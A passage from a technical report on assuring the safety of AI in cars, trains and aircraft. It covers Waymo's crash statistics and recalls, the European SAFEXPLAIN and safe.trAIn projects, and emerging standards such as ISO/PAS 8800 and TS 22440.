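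According to the same report, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. This is a more serious concern, because people are less likely to be killed or seriously injured at low speed. Adjusting for location does not fully remove the problem if the cars take slower streets within the same neighbourhood. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

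The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for judging whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Researchers cannot calculate the crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data are a partial substitute. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims across 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with newer safety features.

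The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends on how many miles Waymo has driven and how many crashes it has had. Its 271 million miles are plenty for comparing injury rates. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, has objected that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, but the size of the human total hardly affects the precision.

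Other companies offer no comparable evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* compares the types of crashes different operators have, but it cannot give crash rates. Calculating them requires mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its mileage.

### What the data cannot yet show about deaths

At the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, crashes would kill about 3.3 people over Waymo's total distance. At that rate, the chance of no deaths would be 4%, just low enough for a record of zero to be statistically significant. The chance of one death or none would be 16%, so a record of one death would not be significant. The US average is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in its areas for a significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

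Waymo's record on serious injuries is encouraging, since crashes that seriously injure people are often similar to those that kill them. But this pattern comes from human drivers' crashes. Software might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still make a rare mistake that is usually fatal, such as driving at speed into a closed lane where people are working. Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in one category partly because a technology that caused only fatal crashes would look safe if serious injuries were counted alone.

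Simulation can add some evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, this tests the software only on human mistakes, so it cannot reveal types of fatal crash that human drivers would not cause.

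### The same fault in every car

Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so they share its faults, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a road sign doesn't pass that mistake on to other drivers. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed several recalls that each covered thousands of vehicles.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before stopped school buses had switched off their warning signals | 3,067 | New software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
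| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions based on weather and location while Waymo worked on a final remedy |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, on all cars by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Remedy still in development when Waymo announced the recall |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update reportedly already installed |

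The flood recall shows how offloading can work without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty taxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road but drove on at reduced speed. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and changed its maps to keep its cars away from roads that might flood. As long as the forecast and the map were right, the software no longer had to decide correctly what to do when a car reached floodwater.

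Construction zones were harder for Waymo's cars to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them. It also expanded remote assistance for cars that had already entered one.

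American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counted that recall as the company's sixth. The problem continued, and California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November after three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls later that month covered the entire driverless fleet. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

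This weakens the assumption behind the crash statistics that cars fail independently, although it does not contradict the statistics themselves, which exclude freeways. The seven cars that failed in May were running the same software in similar conditions on the same day. The confidence intervals do not account for such shared failures. If a rare condition can make many cars fail at once, a long record without failures may only mean that the condition has not yet occurred.

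A fault shared by a whole fleet is also easier to correct. Waymo replaced its software for handling school buses on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

### Why a software update weakens earlier evidence

The formula 3/*r* applies only if the system stays the same, but Waymo's system changes. The school-bus fault followed one such change. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this problem before. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could wrongly determine that a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus was blocking it, and the car could drive on while children might still be crossing.

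The old feature had been in use for all the miles driven before that release, but never with the new predictions. Engineers reviewing only that feature would have found a good service record. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, and the cars received 12 traffic citations before the repair was complete. Since there were no collisions, the fault did not appear in the crash figures.

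It is also unclear whether the repair worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had been adequate. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. This suggests that the problem continued, but it does not prove that the update had no effect, because the period after the repair was much longer and the fleet was growing.

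Retraining a network raises the same difficulty. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. Strictly speaking, the mileage count should then restart from zero.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and that researchers also combine different manufacturers' versions when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Combining the miles is a fair way to find out whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it provides much less evidence about the release now on the road.

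Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026 and drove about 50.7 million more in the following three months, or about 17 million a month. If a new release caused serious crashes at five times the average rate so far, it would be expected to cause about one in its first month, with a 39% chance of causing none. One more serious crash would make the combined reduction fall only from 95% to about 94%. The release would still be safer than the human benchmark, but the combined figure would hide most of the deterioration.

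At the same pace, less than a month without a serious crash could be enough to show that a release beats the human benchmark for serious injuries. Showing the same for deaths would take about 15 months without a death or an update, and the release with the school-bus fault lasted less than three months.

Restarting the mileage count after every update is probably too strict, because a small change to the maps does not invalidate all the evidence about the brakes. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80% in Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million miles and 82% now. This stability is evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases, but for judging that process, the number of releases matters more than the number of miles. If 30 releases in a row had been acceptable, the same statistical reasoning would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one release in ten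 is bad. The August 2025 release would already count against that record.

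## Two European projects that extend the safety process to AI

Waymo designed its own process for approving releases and publishes only part of the evidence. Two publicly funded European projects tried to document a process that other developers could follow and assessors could inspect. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project, covered cars, trains and spacecraft and ran from October 2022 to September 2025. The German project safe.trAIn worked on a driverless regional train and ran from January 2022 to March 2025.

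SAFEXPLAIN tries to close the gap described in the survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues. Five of the survey's ten authors also wrote the project's overview paper, according to the publication list in *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

### Why the V-model does not fit a learned component

Engineers usually develop safety systems by the V-model. They work down the left side of the V, turning safety goals into safety requirements, then into a design for the whole system, and finally into designs for its software and hardware. They then work up the right side, testing each part against the specification at the same level. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, which announces a webinar by two of the project's researchers, describes the goal as a system that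 is safe by construction and says that AI development "crashes head-on" with this process.

The problem starts at the bottom of the V-model, where a programmer would normally turn the last specification into code. safe.trAIn's track detector instead learned from pictures in which people had marked the railway track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) points out that one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. The trained network will reflect that choice even if no requirement mentions it, so the labels have become part of the specification without anyone reviewing them as such.

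Learned components also change testing. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final project report of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) explains that engineers cannot prevent or analyse systematic faults in these components as they can in conventional ones. Engineers have to find the faults by experiment, although tests never cover every situation. Developers also cannot correct a faulty line in a network as they could in a conventional program. They can retrain the network, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere. safe.trAIn therefore added a section, numbered 2½, to the usual railway safety report, focusing on dangerous malfunctions that tests had revealed and developers could not remove.

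The V also ends at or near release. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues write in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) that railway software normally goes months or years between updates because each new assessment takes so long. They expect learned components to need updates throughout their lives, for instance when operators notice odd behaviour, the surroundings change, or the law requires new tests.

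### AI-FSM and its three roles for AI

SAFEXPLAIN kept the V-model and added to it. Its *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that developers use together with ordinary functional safety management. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, its lifecycle covers preparing the training and validation data, training the model, and inference (running the trained model in operation). Each of these stages can go wrong even when the code is correct. The data may contain no children, the training may favour common cases over rare ones, and the finished network may give slightly different answers on the vehicle's computer than in the laboratory.

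CORDIS says that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively by March 2024, but it does not name them, so their independence is hard to judge. They were also assessing a plan for developing products, which is easier to approve than a product.

The project designed different architectures for three roles that learned software can play. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples from a braking car.

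| Role of the learned software | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Adds information that is relevant to safety | Reports that the camera's view is getting worse |
| Intervenes in managing safety | Makes a conventional brake controller act earlier |
| Carries out the safety function | Triggers the brakes itself |

The last role is level A1 in TR 5469, and the second may be too if the software decides on its own. According to CORDIS, SAFEXPLAIN planned to find increasingly complex designs for increasingly demanding uses. The designs add checks around the model to test whether its answer can be trusted. One is an out-of-distribution check, which could flag a dog in front of a system trained only on people. Another tests whether the model is reliable even for familiar inputs, and a third tests whether the image holds enough information, which it may not if two objects overlap.

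These checks are monitors, and most of them are themselves learned or statistical. They lack the independence of the GPS monitor in the taxiing aircraft.

### How shared errors limit a pair of networks

Redundancy is attractive where no conventional system can perform the task. Traditional safety computers run the same calculation two or three times and treat any difference between the results, even a single bit, as a fault. This is too strict for a camera-based detector, which may be 91% confident of a pedestrian in one run and 88% in another without either being wrong. Caro, Brando and Abella (2024), in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, therefore compare what the results mean. They alter the input slightly for each run, for example by adding random noise, and check whether the runs still agree that there is a pedestrian.

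The method needs no special hardware, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center has released a tool for it, *Safexplain DIVRED*. The method should catch random hardware faults and some errors in borderline cases. It is unlikely to help detect a pedestrian hidden under a large umbrella if the network has never learned to recognise pedestrians in that situation, because every run uses the same trained network.

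Two separately trained networks should do better, but how much better depends on how often they fail together. Suppose that each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the car brakes if either of them detects someone. The probability that both miss is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If the errors are independent, B also misses one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that A misses, and the pair misses one pedestrian in a million. If B instead misses a tenth of the pedestrians that A misses, the pair's miss rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

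As with ordinary programs, it is enough that some cases are hard for both. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear against a low sun, and that each network misses 10% of those and nobody else. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent among the pedestrians in low sun, both will miss

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of all pedestrians.

For the pair to miss only one pedestrian in a million, B must miss no more than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that A misses. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need about 3,000 misses by A, with B right every time, by the same rule that gave 3/*r* for Waymo's mileage. A misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so they would have to test the networks on about three million pedestrians. Testing the pair directly for a failure rate of one in a million would take about as many, so measuring independence saves no testing. The car would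 also brake for both networks' false alarms, nearly twice as many as with one network if the false alarms rarely coincide.

Some designs still rely on independence. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, attributes the lower risk of its redundant detector to "stochastic independence between redundant channels". Using different kinds of sensor makes that assumption more plausible, but fog or an unusual obstacle can still affect them together.

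### Three networks and 12,630 road signs

SAFEXPLAIN's measured results come from a small experiment on German road signs by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. They placed three classifiers in sequence, each preceded by a gatekeeper network that estimated whether the classifier would classify the image correctly. If the gatekeeper's score was above 0.9, the classifier answered. Otherwise, the image went to the next pair. If all three gatekeepers rejected the image, it went to something outside the system, which could slow the car or shine a light on the sign.

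| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network without a gatekeeper | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First network with its gatekeeper | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| Three networks with gatekeepers | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three networks, with the last forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The cascade became safer by refusing to answer rather than through redundancy. The first gatekeeper alone reduced wrong answers from 4,738 to 700. The second and third networks made the system answer more often, adding 1,436 right answers and 303 wrong ones, which brought the full cascade's wrong answers to 1,003.

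All three networks failed on at least 2,144 images, or 17% of the total. But the first two networks' errors were roughly independent on the 5,272 images that the first gatekeeper held back. The first network would have been wrong on 77% of these, the second on 66%, and both on 50%, about what independent errors would give. Training the second network on images that the first gatekeeper had rejected may have helped it avoid repeating the first network's mistakes.

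However, the images the gatekeeper held back were the hard ones, and the first network was wrong on less than 10% of the rest. This is the low-sun problem with real data. Even when the networks' errors are independent, many coincide because they fall on the same difficult images. The networks were tiny, and Aldomà and colleagues note that more accurate ones could replace them, so the percentages don't indicate how a production car would perform.

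Less is known about how the project's larger demonstrators performed. By March 2024, the partners had moved the car, rail and space applications onto the project's computer, an NVIDIA Orin, a step CORDIS calls a "key achievement". They had also built a smaller example with the parts that all three applications needed. These results show progress in integration but don't include a failure rate. As the project ended, the partner exida published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which lists test scenarios and conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour.

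### A regional train with no driver to watch the track

Driverless metros have run for years on closed tracks, but a regional train may meet a person, a fallen tree or a landslide on the line. The train manufacturer Siemens Mobility considers conventional automation insufficient for detecting such obstacles, as Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*. The safe.trAIn project's detector was meant to replace the driver's eyes completely, which puts it at level A1 with little chance of offloading.

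The 16 partners, led by Siemens, concentrated on detecting people and large objects on the track, and aimed for SIL 2. Because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, they set the target as the probability that the detector fails when it is needed. Under IEC 61508, SIL 2 then allows the detector to miss between one obstacle in 100 and one in 1,000.

Even the lenient end of the range is hard to demonstrate in service. Testers would need about 300 dangerous encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 100. Because a train has less than one such encounter a year, this would take one train more than 300 years, or a fleet of 300 more than a year, and would expose real people on the track to danger. The project therefore planned to test mainly in simulation.

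Distance makes the task harder. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 480 metres to stop, so it has to recognise a person from that far away, when they fill only a few pixels of the image.

### Three lifecycles and the evidence they produce

Zeller and colleagues connect three lifecycles. The system lifecycle has nine stages, from describing the operational design domain to operating the train. The learning lifecycle has four stages, which produce the network, and the safety lifecycle has six, from hazard analysis to monitoring in service. The learning stages largely overlap with AI-FSM. The table combines these stages with the tests before deployment and adds the kinds of evidence that Zeller, Schnitzer and their colleagues propose.

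| Stage | Work | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Select and label images, collect rare cases, generate artificial images | Labelling guidelines, a knowledge test for those who label, a report on how many labels an inspector has checked |
| Model design | Choose the type and size of network | A written justification approved by independent experts |
| Training | Train the network on the prepared data | Stored records of the data and the network's parameters |
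| Model verification | Measure robustness, uncertainty and other qualities | Results compared with limits; after a failure, developers return to an earlier stage |
| Deployment | Test in simulation, on the real hardware and on a track | Test results and an independent safety assessment |

The lifecycles form a loop. If a train in service meets something unlike its training data, it should go to a safe state and store the images. Developers add the images to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the tests. The new version first runs on the track in "shadow mode", where it processes real images without controlling the train, and the developers let it drive only later. An independent assessor then has to approve the new safety case before the release.

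Zeller and colleagues list open problems at most stages of their process. They do not yet know which measurements of a network would best support a safety argument, or how to update the safety case automatically when the data change. They also do not know how much of an earlier assessment remains valid after retraining. Waymo's updates raise the same difficulty. The process is meant to be continuous, but if an assessor has to start again after each update, updates would again be months or years apart.

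### Turning AI safety concerns into requirements

The project's most reusable product is probably its list of "AI safety concerns", the weaknesses of AI that can make a system dangerous. Schnitzer and colleagues start with the concerns that apply to a system, divide each into specific goals, and write requirements that engineers can mark as met or not met. They then apply measurements and remedies until every requirement is met. The procedure complements AMLAS, which structures the safety argument but does not list AI-specific weaknesses.

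The track detector raises three concerns. For inaccurate labels, developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones, and check that the difference in performance stays below a limit. For artificial images, they compare the network's performance on real and artificial pictures. They also compare its internal activity, because the network could perform similarly on both while processing them differently. For robustness, they test the network under conditions such as dust on the lens and bad weather, and search separately for conditions that nobody had listed. They exclude deliberate attacks because the project judged them very unlikely in its risk analysis.

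For performance, they suggest intersection over union. This is the number of pixels that the network correctly marks as track, divided by the number that either are track or are marked as track. Suppose the track fills 1,000 pixels and the network finds all of them except the 20 farthest away. The score is 980/1,000, or 0.98. This network would pass a requirement on the average score, even though the 20 pixels it misses may show the stretch 480 metres ahead, where the train has to detect a person in time to stop.

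In this method, a team of safety, AI and railway experts sets the limits. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no single threshold suits every application, and that addressing all the concerns does not provide an estimate of the system's "probability of causing harm". A developer can therefore meet every requirement without knowing whether the train will fail to detect one person in 100 or one in ten.

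### The assessor's findings

TÜV Rheinland, a partner in safe.trAIn, examined the project's trial safety case. Röhrig reports that first tests showed the detector was not yet good enough for its intended use. He also found the safety case unconvincing in many respects, including the choice of thresholds and whether the tests were representative and large enough. Some of the evidence consisted of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network, and their interpretation depended heavily on the viewer.

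The project also did not examine whether the many software tools developers used were trustworthy, although errors in those tools could end up in the finished network. It considered building dissimilar detection channels but did not build them. It remained unclear whether the existing components achieved more together than separately.

Part of the explanation is practical. Test data arrived late, the partners extended the project by three months, and they had never planned a complete safety case. Röhrig considers the basic method promising and thinks it mainly needs to be applied more fully and precisely. That may be right, but the project did not test it. More images would help with statistical significance, but they seem unlikely to resolve the malfunctions that developers found and could not remove.

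The partners disagree about how easily the work transfers to other applications. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes the concepts, methods and tools as a "transferable basis" for railways and other industries. Röhrig writes that the approach cannot simply be transferred at present, because it was so specific to this train and covered only parts of the safety case. Both can be true, since another project can reuse the list of concerns now but would have to find its own thresholds and show that they are strict enough.

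### A generic process without a generic measure of safety

Both projects offer a generic order of work for level A1. A developer can attach AI-FSM to an existing safety process, or turn safe.trAIn's concerns into requirements for a different machine. Neither project defines how much evidence a given SIL requires. Röhrig found no universal set of measures that developers could apply directly to reach a particular SIL, so they have to prove case by case that their measures are effective. He adds that assessment then depends strongly on the assessor's expertise.

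Conventional software standards also prescribe processes without measuring failure rates, but engineers have decades of experience with the measures in those standards and can usually remove a fault once they find it. AI-FSM and safe.trAIn have no comparable record, and safe.trAIn's own trial ended with a detector that was not good enough, so it seems fair to ask more of AI.

For now, the projects mainly provide a disciplined way to add monitors and keep records. This is useful, especially for a train, which can often stop safely when a monitor detects an unfamiliar scene. This approach does not address errors that a monitor misses, such as the 700 road signs that the first network misread and its gatekeeper accepted.

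Trials of driverless trains are continuing. After tests in AutomatedTrain, a project with Deutsche Bahn, Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility said that fully automated driving in open rail systems "is feasible" (Global Railway Review). The partners also did preparatory work for future approval, which would still require evidence of how often such a train fails to detect a person on the track.

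## What standards and law require of an AI safety function

When Röhrig assessed safe.trAIn's detector, no standard specified how much evidence a learned component needs. Standards bodies are now writing such documents, and lawmakers have begun to set rules. Most standards are voluntary, but *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) points out that product laws typically require developers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards, research and industry practice, so a manufacturer that does not follow a relevant standard may have to justify that choice.

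### ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform developers but cannot set requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will be able to set them because it will be a technical specification. *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the original proposal as published by the British standards body BSI, explains that the specification is being written because existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

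The project had a false start. It began as a single document, which the committee deleted from its programme in May 2024, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute. It now has three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples of application. All three cover the same uses of AI:

1. AI inside a safety-related function.
2. A conventional safety function that keeps a system containing AI safe.
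3. AI tools that help engineers design, develop and verify safety functions.

The first use includes usage level A1, and the second is offloading to a conventional system. The specification will apply to every type of AI, with extra detail on machine learning. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, explains that developers will have to use part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. The SIL will therefore presumably still come from a standard such as IEC 61508.

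The committee closed its ballot on the draft of TS 22440 part 3 on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development. They found no existing standard on building AI into safety-critical systems, so they had to design their hydrogen-leak predictor around TR 5469.

The published scope shows that the committee does not intend to ban AI from safety functions, but it does not specify what a developer at level A1 will have to prove, whether there will be a maximum SIL, or whether a class III model could ever qualify.

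Kindermann, a participant in the drafting, is head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor manufacturer. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he wrote that the group wanted to introduce AI developers to functional safety management, by which he meant managing requirements, tracking versions and properly proving that the concept works. His message is an informal account of one stage of the work, and the drafts may have changed since. If it is still accurate, TS 22440 will resemble SAFEXPLAIN's AI-FSM and may not settle how much more evidence SIL 4 requires than SIL 1.

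Kindermann also explains why manufacturers want rules. An engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify that risk after an accident, but engineers may one day have to justify leaving out AI that would have prevented one.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers already have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and developers use it alongside the older car standards. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the system directly around it, while ISO 26262 covers everything else, including conventional code that prepares data for the model. ISO 21448 also applies if the function uses complex sensors such as cameras, so the developers of a car that brakes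 for pedestrians would need all three.

Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and assign some of them to the AI. They then work through data, training, testing and safety analysis. If the AI cannot meet a requirement, they change the surrounding system, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor.

ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to assign safety requirements to the AI itself, without always putting a conventional checker around it. The ASIL comes from the analysis of the vehicle under ISO 26262. In return, developers must produce an assurance argument, much like a safety case. The specification has separate sections on analysing the safety of a dataset, collecting data from cars in service, and approving a model again after retraining.

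*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) illustrates the step from vehicle requirements to AI requirements with a module that detects whether an automated car is inside its permitted area. The module's requirements come from sources that include the car's safety requirements, a definition of the module's possible inputs, and weaknesses that engineers discover once the car is in use.

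ISO/PAS 8800 is also weak on this step. Nolte and colleagues note that it takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. It requires developers to trace those requirements down to the AI but gives no specific method for doing so. SMIRK's developers had the same difficulty when they used a detection rate of 93% without showing that it was safe enough.

Nolte and colleagues argue that AI causes only part of the difficulty. A car on public roads will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, whether its software is learned or written by hand. Someone has to decide, for example, how the car should behave when a parked van hides the pavement. AI adds other difficulties, such as showing that the training data cover the situations that matter and that a tiny change in the image will not change the system's output.

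They prefer the definition of AI in ISO/PAS 8800 to broader ones. Under this definition, an AI model produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This includes all machine learning but excludes programs that only follow predefined rules, such as one that applies a braking rule based on distance and speed.

### A battery charge estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied the two standards to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

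The design pairs the network with a conventional monitor. The network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor catches only some of the network's dangerous failures. If it could catch them all, every safety requirement could be assigned to the monitor, and ISO 26262 would be enough. Instead, the network itself must avoid certain errors, such as an estimate that is consistently too low or stuck at a believable value, and showing that it does requires evidence under ISO/PAS 8800.

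To test how faulty inputs affect the network's estimates, the researchers held single input bits at 0 or 1 and compared the new estimates with the originals. The inputs are 64-bit numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Forcing one particular bit to 1 turns an input of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. Forcing a neighbouring bit to 0 turns 0.8 into 0.05, which is within the normal range, so a monitor would need another way to detect the error.

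Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the estimated charge, followed by faults in the current data and then the temperature data. But among the faults that forced a bit to 0, those in the temperature data changed the inputs most, so the size of the input errors alone would not have shown which sensor's faults affected the estimate most.

This is useful evidence about the network's weaknesses, but it does not show that the estimator is safe. Skoglund and colleagues did not set an ASIL or a limit on acceptable error, and they tested the network without its monitor. The network was trained on only six discharge cycles, although the danger arises during charging. They consider the results illustrative for charging too.

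The monitor may also share a weakness with the network, because both use voltage and temperature. A voltage sensor stuck at a low value could make a full battery appear empty to both. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation would need an extra term for this. Skoglund and colleagues leave the monitor's effectiveness to future work.

### A full standard and a target for failures

ISO has started developing ISO/PAS 8800 into a full international standard. In October 2026, it registered a first part for definitions and a second for general requirements, according to ISS's *ISO/AWI 8800-2*. Later parts are meant to cover particular methods such as machine learning. A separate technical report applying ISO/PAS 8800 to example uses has been in preparation since June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

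China is leading another international standard on AI safety in cars, with a joint project leader from the United States. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by China Radio International, Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that existing principles need measurable targets and that autonomous driving should have at most one failure in 10,000 hours of operation. Developers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

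If perception, prediction, planning and control had equal shares of the allowed failure rate, each could fail once in 40,000 hours. Adding the four rates gives an upper limit of one failure in 10,000 hours for the whole system, and the developers would not have to assume that the failures are independent.

An advantage of the target is that developers can test whether they meet it. By the rule of 3/*r*, they would need 30,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident that they do. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take a month to drive that long in total.

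The target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours is also lenient, at ten times the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows at SIL 1. At 30 mph, 10,000 hours is 300,000 miles, and human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. If every failure injured someone, a car that only just met the target would be about as dangerous as those drivers. Many failures might end in a harmless stop, but the report does not explain what Li counts as a failure.

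### Aviation guidance assumes a person

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with a person and may carry out decisions that the person can override, and level 3 AI acts much more independently. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency proposed formal guidance that builds on this work.

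A collision avoidance network such as those for ACAS Xu could fit this guidance if a remote pilot oversees the drone and can override its turns. If the network acts alone, it belongs at level 3, for which the concept paper has no complete set of objectives.

EASA's main requirement for the model is "learning assurance", which replaces some of the evidence that engineers would get from reviewing ordinary code. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must also show that the trained model works on new data and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. How rigorous this work must be depends on how severe a failure would be, as with other aircraft software.

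SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have jointly drafted a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It adds steps for data, training and verification to the established processes for aircraft systems, software and hardware. It covers models that finish learning before they enter service. Even when a developer follows the process, the regulator decides whether an aircraft may fly without a supervisor.

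### UL 4600 and VDE-AR-E 2842-61

The American standard UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles, that operate without a person watching them. UL Standards & Engagement first published it in 2020. Developers must present a safety case, an argument that the product is safe, and the standard contains long lists of hazards and mistakes that the argument must address. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. The standard does not prescribe how developers must build the system or set a pass mark for its driving.

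UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is wrong. For example, Waymo's safety case might claim that its cars wait for stopped school buses. A useful indicator would be how often its cars pass a stopped school bus, because this can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a German series of application rules for autonomous systems that use AI. Like the V-model, it starts with the whole system and works down to its components. For an AI component, developers follow a planned sequence of steps suited to the type of AI and collect evidence at each one. The series treats safety as one part of trustworthiness, alongside qualities such as security.

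| Document | Can AI hold a safety function alone? | Integrity level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 22440, in draft | Its scope includes AI in safety functions, but the conditions are not public | Presumably from the standard used with it | Not public |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if the assurance argument supports it | ASIL from ISO 26262 | Argument, data analysis, tests and monitoring in service |
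| EASA's concept paper | No, a person assists or oversees | Aviation's existing levels | Learning assurance and explanations that people can use |
| ARP6983 and ED-324 | The regulator decides | Aviation's existing levels | Records of data, training and verification |
| UL 4600 | Yes | No scale of its own | Safety case, independent assessment and performance indicators |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Yes, if the argument supports it | Depends on the risk of the application | Argument built from system to component |

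The argument-based approaches can accommodate almost any technology, but they give the assessor wide discretion. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether SMIRK's three simulated people are enough for independent verification, and UL 4600 does not specify a minimum.

### When the law requires a supervisor

Legal requirements for a supervisor depend more on the product than on the AI. The same network could recognise people for any of the machines below.

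| Product | Person the law expects | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance | A driver who watches the road throughout | UN Regulation No. 171 |
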